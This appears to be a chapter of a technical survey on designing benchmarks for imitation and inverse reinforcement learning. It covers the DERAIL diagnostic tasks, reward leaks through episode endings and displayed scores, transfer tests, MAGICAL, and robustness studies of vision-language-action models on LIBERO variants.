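A sailing simulator separated the methods far better. The agent steers a boat to a goal while the wind changes at random, and the reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as sailing across the wind or changing tack. Five of the weights lie between −1 and −4, and the sixth, for sailing straight into the wind, is −100,000. The expert's return was −11.76, and maximum likelihood matched it. Policy matching scored −1,630 and multiplicative weights −15,440, although their policies agreed with the expert's in 91% and 84% of states. With the one-step gradient, policy matching agreed with the expert in 93.9% of states and scored −416, while one version of maximum likelihood had the same agreement and matched the expert's return.

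Most of the lost return came from a few wrong actions against the wind. A domain with a few critical states can therefore reveal errors that don't show up in a count of matching actions. But with a penalty that large, one mistake can have an outsized effect on an average over ten runs, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much of the reward each method got wrong.

### Three design rules and what they cost

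Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a suite of very small tasks for imitation and reward learning, which they compare to the unit tests that programmers write for single functions. They propose three rules for choosing such tasks:

- Isolation: each task should test one thing, either a capability or the absence of a known flaw.
- Parsimony: each task should be as simple as possible.
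- Coverage: the suite as a whole should test a broad range of capabilities.

When a domain isolates one difficulty, a failure is easy to interpret, but a pass doesn't show how a method handles several difficulties together. For example, a method may cope with noise and with random outcomes separately but fail when both are present.

Parsimony keeps the tests fast enough to repeat many times and allows methods that need a full transition table to be tested. It also makes some tasks so small that an algorithm can solve them by luck. Some difficulties can't be reproduced in a small task, and Freire and colleagues accept that testing whether a method scales to large inputs may need a lot of computation.

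Coverage is supposed to give confidence that an algorithm that passes every task will also do well on general-purpose tasks, but Freire and colleagues did not test this. They also drew their tasks partly from personal experience and published accounts of bugs, so the suite mostly covers flaws that were already known.

Larger and more realistic benchmarks don't avoid these problems. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compares versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from different benchmark suites. The choice of version can drastically change how well a reinforcement learning algorithm appears to perform, and the versions "do not even seem to be representative of each other". When an algorithm fails on one of them, a researcher has little information about why.

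For their comparison, Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds and 500,000 time steps per run. They computed the learned policy's exact expected return in environments with discrete states and estimated it in the others by averaging over 1,000 episodes. They scaled returns in the usual way, between those of a random policy and an optimal one. As a baseline, they trained a policy on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

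Freire and colleagues gave the imitation methods as many time steps of optimal demonstrations as of training, far more than a researcher could normally collect, so the suite does not show which method needs the least data. They also used mostly default settings without tuning, so a poor score may reflect bad defaults.

### RiskyPath, step by step

RiskyPath tests for the flaw in maximum-entropy IRL that the earlier coin-toss example illustrated. The agent starts in state $s_0$ and has to reach the goal $s_2$. It can go through $s_1$, which always works, or take a shortcut that leads to $s_2$ half the time and to a bad state $s_3$ the other half. The goal has a reward of 1 and $s_3$ has a reward of −100.

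If each reward counts once, the safe route is worth 1 and the shortcut $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-100) = -49.5$. In the suite, an episode lasts five steps and the agent collects its current state's reward at every step. The safe route passes through $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_2, s_2$ and returns 3. The shortcut reaches the goal one step sooner, so it returns 4 if it works and −400 if it doesn't, or −198 on average. An optimal demonstrator therefore always takes the safe route.

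Suppose that maximum-entropy IRL tries the true reward as a candidate. The trajectory formula then gives the three possible paths these weights:

| Path | Return | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 3 | $e^3 \approx 20.1$ |
| Shortcut, good outcome | 4 | $\tfrac{1}{2}e^4 \approx 27.3$ |
| Shortcut, bad outcome | −400 | $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-400} \approx 0$ |

The modelled demonstrator takes the shortcut with probability $27.3/47.4 \approx 0.58$. Making $s_3$ ten times worse would not change this probability, because the formula treats the bad outcome as a path that the demonstrator can decline to follow. In reality, the demonstrator chooses only whether to take the shortcut, and the outcome is random.

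The true reward therefore poorly explains a demonstrator who always takes the safe route, so the learner will fit a different one. If the agent passes through $s_1$ only once, the safe route is $2e^{r_1 - r_2}$ times as probable as the lucky shortcut, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the learned rewards of $s_1$ and the goal. To make the safe route 95% probable, the learner has to set $r_1$ about 2.25 higher than $r_2$, which would imply that the demonstrator prefers $s_1$ to the goal.

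Maximum causal entropy IRL averages over chance outcomes before it compares the two actions, so it compares −198 with 3. Under the true reward, the modelled demonstrator therefore takes the safe route practically every time. The true reward already explains the demonstrations, so fitting them does not move the learner away from it.

In Freire and colleagues' tests, maximum-entropy IRL did badly on RiskyPath and the causal version did well, as this analysis predicts. The other algorithms mostly avoided the problem because they use single state-action pairs rather than whole trajectories. RiskyPath is a good diagnostic task because it separates two similarly named methods for a reason that researchers can work out on paper.

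### Noise, exploration and continuous control

NoisyObs is a five-by-five grid where the agent has to reach the centre and stay there. The agent observes its two coordinates followed by 20 random numbers, and the learner has to find out which entries matter. Behavioural cloning was nearly optimal here.

Results on this task are harder to interpret when the algorithm learns from preference comparisons. Freire and colleagues varied the number of random entries on a larger grid, running 24 seeds for 3 million steps each. The mean return was higher with 50 random entries than with 5 or 500. More noise lowered the best return a run could reach but made bad runs rarer. They suspect that with little noise the policy settles on a few trajectories too early, leaving the learner nothing informative to compare. If so, a task designed to test robustness to noise was partly measuring exploration, which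 shows how hard it is to test one ability in isolation.

Branching is designed to test exploration. The agent makes ten binary choices in a row and gets a reward only if all ten are right, so a random policy succeeds about once in 1,024 episodes. Methods that learn from demonstrations can copy the sequence. The preference learner must find it by chance several times before it can learn anything from comparisons, and it did worse.

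In Parabola, the agent moves right at constant speed and chooses how far to move up or down at each step to follow a random parabola. Its reward is the negative squared distance from the curve. Most algorithms did well, but behavioural cloning performed close to random. The AIRL implementation from the imitation library came close to the expert, while the one from Justin Fu's research code did worse than random.

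Cloning also matched the expert on LargestSum, a one-step task where the agent picks the half of a 50-number list with the larger sum, while most other methods fell short. Cloning scored zero on Sort, where the agent puts four numbers in order by swapping them. Freire and colleagues conjecture that cloning generalises badly to new states because, unlike reward learning, it has no built-in bias towards goal-directed behaviour. But cloning matched the expert on ProcGoal, where the agent walks to a random goal on a large grid and most starting positions are new to it. They suggest that discrete states and actions made generalising easier there.

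The suite was most useful for improving a single method. Freire and colleagues tried three changes to the preference learner, all meant to make it explore more. Adding occasional random actions to the trajectories used for comparison gave scores similar to or better than the original's on every task. A bonus for unfamiliar states raised the score on Branching but did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because the agent explored too much. On a single large benchmark, the gain and the losses could easily have cancelled out.

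### Episodes that end early

The most damaging leak of task information in common test domains comes from the rule for ending an episode. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls over, and MountainCar episodes end when the car reaches the top. Both rules build information about the task into the environment, where a learner can pick it up without looking at the reward.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced how this distorts GAIL and AIRL. Both reward the policy according to the discriminator's output $D$, the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. When an episode ends, the usual implementation counts every later reward as zero. The sign of the reward before the end then decides whether the agent tries to go on or to stop:

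- The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive and favours long episodes.
- The reward $\log D$ is always negative and favours short ones.
- AIRL's reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can have either sign. Early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy behaviour, so the rewards are mostly negative and the agent often learns to quit.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A perfectly trained discriminator $D$ outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the final step, and 0 for the step back, which the demonstrator never takes. With natural logarithms, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is then 0.69, 1.10 and 0, respectively.

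With $\gamma = 0.99$, the demonstrator's route has a return of $0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$. The detour has a return of about 2.44, because the agent collects 0.69 a second time and the final 1.10 is barely discounted. The demonstrator's route has the higher return only if the first step's reward is less than $(1-\gamma^2)/\gamma \approx 0.02$ times the last one's, but here the ratio is 0.63. With these rewards, $\gamma$ would have to be below about 0.73 for the demonstrator's route to have the higher return under GAIL.

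On Hopper the same bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5. The agent received the same positive reward at every step and never saw a demonstration, yet it reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning. A score like this on Hopper therefore doesn't show that an agent learned anything from the expert.

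The bias hurts performance on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to touch a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible, and people using virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. With the positive reward and the usual treatment of episode endings, the agent failed completely.

Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. Without this change, if the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, an agent that survives forever collects a discounted reward of $0.69/0.01 = 69$, while one that stops right away collects almost nothing. With it, the end state also gives 0.69 per step, so the agent has no reason to prefer surviving or stopping. The learner then imitated the arm demonstrations quickly.

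### EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−

Freire and colleagues turned Kostrikov's example into a pair of tasks. The agent alternates between two states for up to ten steps and can end the episode at every second step. In EarlyTerm+ each step has a reward of +1, so the best policy never ends the episode. The reward is −1 per step in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy ends the episode at the first opportunity.

A random policy lasts 3.875 steps on average, a policy that quits as soon as possible lasts two, and one that never quits lasts ten. Their rescaled scores are as follows.

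| Policy | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| Never quits | 1.00 | −3.27 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Quits as soon as possible | −0.31 | 1.00 |

Freire and colleagues cut scores off at −1 to keep the tasks comparable, so the worst failures on EarlyTerm− look milder in their results than they were.

Three implementations of GAIL, all supposed to be the same algorithm, gave different results on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, even though the demonstrations made the right behaviour obvious. The versions from the imitation library and from Stable Baselines, a collection of reinforcement learning algorithms, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. Fu's version did the reverse. An evaluation only on Hopper, where the agent gets more reward for surviving longer, would favour the first two, and one only on MountainCar would favour the third.

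The preference learner gave erratic results on both tasks, matching the expert in some runs and the random policy in others. This implementation compares trajectory fragments of equal length, and since every step has the same reward, all fragments tie. The comparisons therefore provided no information, and the learner kept the arbitrary reward it started with.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the same "stay alive" failure in robot tasks that end on success. It presents a fix from an earlier imitation method, which subtracts an upper bound from the learned reward so that the reward is always negative. This works when episodes end in success, but it requires knowing that in advance. On a task like Hopper, the same shift would encourage the robot to fall.

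*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports a particularly clear case in a method that fine-tunes an existing policy so that a human supervisor has to intervene less often. Each episode stops when the supervisor intervenes. Treating that stop as a true ending made the policy avoid interventions even when the reward for them was zero. The policy drifted away from the behaviour it was supposed to preserve, and its success rate collapsed. The fix was to stop recording at the intervention but still count the estimated value of the next state, as if the episode had continued.

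### Scores on the screen

Atari games are also popular test domains, but many show the score on the screen. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained neural networks to predict the reward of a transition from the screen. They trained the networks on the true rewards, which is easier than inferring rewards from behaviour. They then blurred one part of the picture at a time and measured how much the prediction changed.

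In Breakout, where a ball knocks out blocks, the network relied mainly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it relied on the score display. The difference arises because Seaquest updates the displayed score when it gives the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. In Seaquest, the network only had to notice that some pixels had changed, without reading the digits.

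When Michaud and colleagues removed the score, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. A policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward still performed fairly well under the true reward, so measuring only the return would have missed most of the problem.

They found a similar shortcut in a gridworld without a score. The goal appeared at random in one of two corners, and the agent got a reward of 1 for covering it. The network learned to output 0 if a goal was visible anywhere and 1 otherwise. On the training data this output matches the true reward, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent stands on it. When they edited the image to remove the goal, the network predicted a reward of almost 1 even though the agent had not reached it. Policies trained on the faulty reward still did nearly as well as those trained on the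 true one, even in a new grid with two goals. The flaw would matter if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, since the agent would head for that object.

Researchers had been hiding parts of the screen that track the reward for some years. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) covers the score with a black rectangle in all seven of its Atari games, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) masks the score, the number of lives left, and the part of Enduro's dashboard that shows the car's position in the race. The parts to hide differ between games, so a designer has to check each game's screen for anything that tracks the reward.

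### Repairs

The 2017 preference paper also removed variable-length episodes. Episodes no longer end when a simulated robot falls. Instead, the robot receives a penalty that encourages it to stay within the permitted range, and the learner has to infer this penalty like any other part of the reward. In the Atari games, the agent gets no signal when it loses a life or when the game restarts.

The imitation library's maintainers recommend the same approach, under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". They note that a learner can solve MountainCar or CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. They also argue that Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy doesn't close the leak, but only lets all algorithms exploit it equally. That seems right for a benchmark, because the learned end state removes an arbitrary bias from the algorithm,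 but the learner can still solve the task by noticing whether the demonstrator's episodes end early or late.

By default, the library doesn't allow GAIL, AIRL or the preference learner to train on episodes of variable length. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning or DAgger, which learn from individual transitions. Users can override it, and the maintainers give some cases where this may be reasonable, such as a robot that solves a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. The ending then leaks a little information about staying upright but none about solving the cube. The maintainers still ask researchers to disclose the leak.

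DERAIL's tasks are part of a larger suite called seals, which also contains repaired versions of popular environments. According to the *seals User Guide* by HumanCompatibleAI, which maintains the suite, the repairs remove side channels such as episode boundaries and displayed scores. They also add any information the learner needs to compute the reward. For example, if a robot's reward depends on how far it has moved but the observation leaves out its position, no method can learn the reward exactly.

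The Atari repairs are incomplete. HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications* describes Atari games that have constant-length episodes but mostly still show the score. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* lists score masks for seven games. Researchers using an Atari game from the suite should check which version they have.

Fixed-length episodes take more computing time because they continue long after the pole has fallen, when nothing the learner does matters. Fixing the length also doesn't settle how far ahead the learner should plan. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) shows that the horizon an IRL method assumes limits how complex the policies it considers can be, and so affects overfitting when demonstrations are few. The paper suggests learning the horizon together with the reward, and uses cross-validation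 to choose it. A benchmark that gives every method the demonstrator's own discount factor makes that choice for the learner, and may favour methods that happen to work well with that value.

### Checks to run before using a domain

A designer can find many of these faults without running any imitation algorithm. The easiest check is to train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on a constant reward, once with +1 per step and once with −1. If all episodes have the same length, every policy has the same return under a constant reward, so the agent has nothing to learn and should score about as well as a random policy. If either version scores well under the true reward, the episode endings are providing information about the task. Kostrikov and colleagues in effect ran this check on Hopper, and an agent trained on a constant reward scored well.

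Another check is to write and score two policies, one that stays alive as long as it can and one that quits as soon as it can. EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− are useful as a pair because each policy gets a perfect score on one task and a negative score on the other. Either task alone would give a perfect score to a policy that uses no information about the demonstrator.

The designer can also draw random reward functions, find the optimal policy for each, and score those policies under the true reward. On EarlyTerm+, if the reward for each of the two states is drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, the agent is equally likely to stay or quit, so these policies score about 0.35 on average. A single run that matches the expert is therefore weak evidence of learning. Fifteen matches in fifteen runs would be very unlikely by chance, but an algorithm with a built-in bias toward positive rewards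 would produce them every time.

A useful baseline for a gridworld is a reward of 1 in the best cell and 0 everywhere else. If this baseline's EVD is close to zero, the grid has the weakness that Ratia and colleagues noticed, and a low EVD for an IRL method on that grid means only that the method found the goal.

To tell a bad reward from a failed training run, the designer should also train a policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm and budget used for the learned rewards. Freire and colleagues' PPO baseline did not reach the expert's level in every run on Sort, even though it trained on the true reward.

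## Did the learner infer the objective or copy the behaviour?

A learner that inferred the goal and one that memorised a route can get the same score, even in a domain that passes all of those checks. Suppose the demonstrator on the four-by-four board always starts in the lower-left corner, moves up three times and then right three times. One learner stores those six moves, and another infers that the upper-right corner is the goal. Both get a return of −4.69, and any other score computed from that start on that board would also be the same for both.

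Changing the starting cell hardly helps to tell the two learners apart, because three moves up and three to the right lead to the upper-right corner from anywhere on the board. The learner that memorised those moves just wastes a few of them. Blocking the cell above the start is a better test. The memoriser bumps into the block three times and ends up in the lower-right corner, while the learner that inferred the goal goes around the block.

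### The ant with disabled legs

Most standard benchmarks test a learner in the environment where it was trained, so a high score doesn't show whether it inferred the objective or copied the behaviour. When Fu and colleagues compared imitation methods on Ant, GAIL scored 1,358.7 and AIRL 1,238.6, against 1,537.9 for the demonstrator and −108.1 for a random policy. They call the difference between the two methods negligible and concede that such experiments are in a sense "testing on the training set".

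The objective in these tasks is also easy to guess. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) point out in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* that the goal in most of Gym's MuJoCo tasks is to run forward. A learner with a built-in preference for moving forward would have the right objective before it saw any demonstrations. The demonstrations would then help it only with motor control, such as coordinating its legs.

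Fu and colleagues therefore ran transfer experiments, in which a new policy trains on the learned reward in a changed environment. In their random worlds of 16 states, they changed the transition table. Policies trained on an AIRL reward that depended only on the state behaved optimally, while those trained on a reward that also depended on the action did little better than random. In a small maze, they moved the wall so that the agent had to pass it on the right instead of the left. Only policies trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently, because the state-action rewards favoured the old route, which was now blocked.

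Leaving the action out of the reward helps because, as the three-state example showed, a table of rewards for actions depends on the old transitions. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's policy equals the true one up to a constant. The proof requires every pair of states to be connected by a chain of links, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Leaving out the action hurts when the true reward depends on it. The state-only methods did poorly on LargestSum, a task of this kind from Freire and colleagues.

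The best-known transfer experiment changes the robot itself. The demonstrator is a healthy ant that runs forward. For the test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two of the ant's front legs. Qureshi, Boots and Yip (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of test and note that the crippled ant can't move sideways as the healthy one does, so it has to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs.

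The policy GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. Fu and colleagues call the behaviour their rewards produce after transfer optimal or near-optimal. That is generous, because the AIRL policy's score was 41% of the score of the policy trained on the true reward.

Other researchers have had mixed results with AIRL on altered ants. *f-IRL* (2020) could not match Fu and colleagues' published score on the disabled ant and used that score in its comparison. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg and −11.6 on one whose legs were all twice as long.

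These tests catch copying, since the disabled ant makes no progress with a copied gait. They are weak tests of inference, because a learner can pass with any reward that rises with forward speed. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) makes the demonstrations matter a little more. Its learner sees one demonstration of an ant walking either forward or backward before the researchers disable the legs, so it has to infer the direction from the demonstration, but there are only two possibilities.

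### InitShift

Changing the environment can also go too far. InitShift, one of the DERAIL tasks, is a tree with seven states. From state $s$, action 0 leads to state $2s+1$ and action 1 to state $2s+2$. Only the four leaves have a reward:

| Leaf | Path from the root | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | action 0, action 0 | +1 |
| 4 | action 0, action 1 | −1 |
| 5 | action 1, action 0 | −1 |
| 6 | action 1, action 1 | +2 |

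The demonstrator starts at the root, state 0, and always takes action 1 twice to collect a reward of +2. The learner starts at state 1, on the other branch, and can reach only leaves 3 and 4. It should take action 0, which earns +1. A random policy gets 0 on average.

Freire and colleagues found that methods with state-action rewards did worse than random here. Every demonstrated action was action 1, so these methods tended to give action 1 a positive weight regardless of state, even though at state 1 it leads to the leaf with reward −1. Methods with state-only rewards performed closer to the random policy. The demonstrations contain only states 0, 2 and 6, so the learned rewards of leaves 3 and 4 depend on the learner's random initialization.

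No method could have determined from these demonstrations which of leaves 3 and 4 has the higher reward. If the designer swapped their rewards, the demonstrator would behave the same way, so a learner that sees only demonstrations would receive the same data. If the learner takes action 0 with probability $p$, its expected reward is $2p-1$ in the original tree and $1-2p$ in the swapped one, which average to 0 for every $p$.

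In the swapped tree, the state-action methods would do better than random without having inferred anything more. Their low score on InitShift is good evidence that they carried over a habit, but it doesn't show that they are worse than the other methods at judging what the demonstrator wanted. Freire and colleagues designed the task to illustrate this limit of demonstrations and expected the failures.

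Only the preference learner succeeded. It generates its own trajectories from state 1 and learns from comparisons of them based on the true reward, which gives it direct evidence about leaves 3 and 4.

### What the demonstrations have to settle

A test of inferred intent is fair only if the demonstrations contain enough to settle it. To make this precise, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that the demonstrations leave open. The smallest loss that a learner can guarantee in the test variant is

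$$\min_\pi \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \left[\, J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi)\, \right].$$

The demonstrations contain enough information to solve the test if the learner can guarantee a loss close to zero under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$. In InitShift, let $\mathcal{R}$ contain the true reward and the swapped one, and let $p$ be the probability that the learner acts optimally under the true reward. It loses $2-2p$ under the true reward and $2p$ under the swapped one, so the lowest loss it can guarantee is 1, which it gets by choosing at random with $p = 1/2$.

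A small change would make the test fair. The leaves could be green or red, with reward only on the green ones, and the demonstrations could include trees with the green leaf on the left and trees with it on the right. A learner would then have the evidence it needs to choose between a green leaf and a red one on a new branch. If the green leaf were always on the right in the demonstrations, "take the green leaf" and "go right" would fit them equally well, and the test would be unfair again.

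Deciding which rewards to put in $\mathcal{R}$ is difficult. If it contains every reward that fits the demonstrations, hardly any test with new states is fair, because the reward could be different in those states. Even in the coloured tree, the demonstrator might like green leaves on the trees it has visited and hate them everywhere else. A designer has to rule out such rewards as unreasonable. Toyer and colleagues do this by arguing that a human observer should be able to infer the goal from a handful of demonstrations well enough to solve the test variants.

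### MAGICAL

Toyer and colleagues built this requirement into their benchmark, MAGICAL. Its eight tasks take place in a two-dimensional world, where a robot with a gripper pushes blocks around. The blocks come in four colours and four shapes, and the floor may have coloured goal regions. In the simplest tasks, the robot pushes a block to the opposite corner or drives into a region. In harder ones, it lines up all the blocks, finds a duplicate of a given block, or sorts scattered blocks into clusters by colour or shape.

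Each task has a scoring function, one demonstration variant and a set of test variants. All demonstrations come from the demonstration variant, which has a fixed starting arrangement. The researchers recorded 25 demonstrations per task with a keyboard, deliberately using several strategies. Each training run used ten of the 25 demonstrations.

The scoring function takes a whole trajectory and returns a number from 0, for doing nothing, to 1, for a perfect demonstrator. In MatchRegions, the robot has to push all blocks of the goal region's colour into the region and leave the others out. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of target blocks, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of other blocks and $\mathcal{G}$ the set of blocks in the region at the end, the score is

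$$\frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{G}|}{|\mathcal{T}|} \times \left(1 - \frac{|\mathcal{D} \cap \mathcal{G}|}{|\mathcal{G}|}\right).$$

With three target blocks, a robot that brings in two of them and one wrong block scores $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.44$.

A scoring function doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for single steps, so it can express goals that are awkward to write as a reward. In FixColour, where the robot removes the one block that doesn't match its region, the score also depends on whether every other region still holds its original block. The drawback is that MAGICAL has no true reward function to compare with a learned one, so researchers can grade an IRL method only by the policies its reward produces.

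Each task has a fixed episode length, the same in all its variants, so that the end of an episode reveals nothing about the goal. It ranges from 40 steps for driving into a region to 320 for clustering. There are seven kinds of test variant:

| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| Jitter | positions and orientations shift by up to 5% of their range |
| Layout | positions and orientations are completely random |
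| Colour | blocks get new colours (or the goal region does, if there are no blocks) |
| Shape | blocks get new shapes |
| CountPlus | the number of blocks changes, along with their shapes, colours and positions |
| Dynamics | friction and motor strength change slightly |
| All | every change that applies to the task |

Toyer and colleagues left out variants in which the demonstrations would leave the goal ambiguous. The task of pushing a block to the opposite corner has no Layout variant because, if the block started somewhere else, a learner could not tell whether the demonstrator wanted it in the top left corner or opposite its starting position. The task of driving into a region never has more than one region, for a similar reason.

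They report no experiment with human observers, so the claim that a person could infer each goal rests on their judgement. They do cite evidence that 14-month-old infants can generalise a demonstration to objects of a different colour or shape and to a different-looking room.

The main results are below, averaged over the tasks that have each variant, with five training runs per task.

| Method | Demonstration variant | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
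|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Small shifts barely affected performance, but new layouts reduced it sharply. On FindDupe, the task of finding a duplicate block, GAIL scored 0.98 in the demonstration variant, 0.97 on Jitter and 0.10 on Layout. On FixColour, the robot drove a similar forward arc wherever it started.

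The averages include some tasks on which the methods scored poorly even in the demonstration variant. The researchers wanted existing methods to solve every demonstration variant, so that the difficulty would lie in generalising. But on the colour-clustering task, cloning scored 0.16 and GAIL 0.12 in that variant. Their scores of 0.01 on the Layout variant are therefore little evidence about generalisation, since neither method could do the task in the first place.

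Results on a single variant are easy to misread, as a comparison of camera views shows. In MoveToRegion, the task of driving into the one goal region, GAIL with the default robot-centred view scored 0.71 on Layout and 0.40 on Colour. With a fixed view of the whole workspace, it scored 0.08 on Layout and 0.95 on Colour. The 0.08 suggests that the robot with the fixed view was more or less driving to a memorised spot, which would also produce a high Colour score. From the 0.95 alone, it would look as if the robot had learned that the region's colour is irrelevant.

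The standard remedies helped only with small changes. Slightly shifting, rotating and recolouring the training images and adding noise to them raised cloning's score on Jitter from 0.37 to 0.56, but on Layout only from 0.12 to 0.14. Training on all eight tasks at once lowered cloning's average on Colour from 0.39 to 0.30. Toyer and colleagues suspect that the policy used colour to tell the tasks apart.

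These failures are not very surprising. All demonstrations of a task begin from the same arrangement, so "make these movements" fits the data as well as "push the red blocks into the red region". People dismiss the first reading because they know what objects are and what demonstrations are usually for. A network that learns from ten recordings lacks this knowledge, and Toyer and colleagues expected that learners would need other sources of information.

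### Robots that are told the goal

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Many of them build on models trained on large collections of images and text. The instruction states the objective, so they don't have to infer it from behaviour. Their most popular benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in which a program checks whether the robot has done what the instruction asked.

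Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with tiny shifts in where the objects start. They changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings, and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. The models succeeded more than 90% of the time on standard LIBERO, but almost always failed when objects moved or the task changed. The strongest, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time on one suite with moved objects, where the other two scored zero.

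Some examples look very much like replay. A model told to pick up the salad dressing reached for a can of alphabet soup that had replaced the bottle. When the bottle was simply removed, the model grasped at the empty spot. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

No demonstration shows what to do when the target is missing or the instruction is gibberish, so the last two examples don't measure whether the model has the right objective. They do show that its movements hardly depended on the bottle or the instruction. Moving the bottle a short distance is a fairer test, because the instruction still applies.

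In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of ten models, changing one factor at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Robot's starting pose | Instruction reworded | New background | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
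| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera or the robot causes the biggest drops, but these are poor evidence of copying, because a model could have learned what to pick up and still misjudge where it is from an unfamiliar angle. Fei and colleagues got a more informative result when they split the last column in two. For half of the models, adding distracting objects reduced performance only a little, while moving the target object reduced it a lot.

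OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. When both the instruction and the goal changed, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to reach for the original object.

The models seem to have learned to react to familiar scenes in familiar ways. Nearly all of them failed when every camera image was black, so they weren't just replaying fixed movements. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions. That fits OpenVLA-OFT but not OpenVLA, which lost 49.7 points when the instruction was merely reworded.

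Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists overall scores of 84.6% for π0.5 and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8%, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, but scores only 60.9% when the camera is moved. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) also does worse with moved cameras, scoring 65.67% against 94.92% with changed lighting.

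These totals provide very little evidence about whether a model inferred the objective. According to *DIVA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, and about 70% of them change only the camera, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the robot's starting pose. Another 1,537 reword the instruction but keep the task. The remaining 1,525 add distracting objects or move the target. No variant gives the robot a different goal in a familiar scene, so a model that ignored its instructions could still get a high score. Fei and colleagues' soup-and-sauce test was a separate experiment.

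LIBERO-PRO includes changed tasks, but its average score can hide how a model performs on them. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports that π0 averages 36.0% over the five kinds of change, compared with 88.5% on LIBERO. A model that scored 90% on reworded instructions and restyled objects, and zero on the other three kinds, including the changed tasks, would also average 36%.

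## Who should produce the demonstrations?

The demonstrations in InitShift come from an optimal agent, and those in MAGICAL come from researchers using a keyboard. A designer who has chosen a reward and some test variants still has to decide whose behaviour the learner will see. There are four common sources of demonstrations.

| Source | What the designer knows | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
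| Exact planner | the reward and the probability of every action in every state | that the agents people care about plan in a similar way |
| Trained reinforcement learning agent | the reward it trained on and the return it reaches | that it learned to pursue that reward well |
| Simulated agent with planted errors | the reward and the error | that real agents make errors like this one |
| People given a task | the instruction and whether they carried it out | that they wanted nothing else |

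Exact planners are available only for small environments. Trained agents work in larger ones but can be far from optimal. In tests by Gleave and colleagues, for example, DAgger outscored the trained agent on a running robot task.

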